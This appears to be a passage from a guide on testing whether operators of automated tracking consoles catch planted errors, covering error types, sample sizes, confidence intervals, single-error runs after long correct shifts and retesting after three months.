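Half of the planted errors should be visible on the console, such as an aircraft labelled as descending while its altitude rises, and half should be detectable only through an outside source, such as a radio call that an actor answers. If all the errors were visible on the console, one with a good evidence panel could pass the test even though operators had no way to catch a swapped track.

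The number of planted errors matters more than the number of recommendations. If operators catch 16 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71–87%. If 24 operators each meet six errors for every combination of console and workload, each condition will have 144. A difference of 15 percentage points would then be about two and a half standard errors, before allowing for the fact that one person's mistakes tend to resemble each other. Swaroop and colleagues, for example, could predict from the first half of a session who would follow too much wrong advice in the second half. The buyer should therefore look at each operator's results as well as the average.

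Six errors in a short run will make operators suspicious. A second part of the test should give each operator several shifts of correct advice and then a single error. With 24 operators, this gives only 24 observations, so if half of the operators accept the error, the plausible range for the true acceptance rate is 29–71%. The estimate is imprecise, but the test is much closer to the situation that worries commanders.

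The buyer should decide before the first run how many wrong rejections it would tolerate to prevent one wrong acceptance, and how many seconds the safeguard may take for each kind of target. Otherwise it will be tempted to choose whichever measure makes its favoured console look best. The buyer should also retest the same operators after three months of ordinary use, because a confirmation window that catches errors on the first day may catch none by then.
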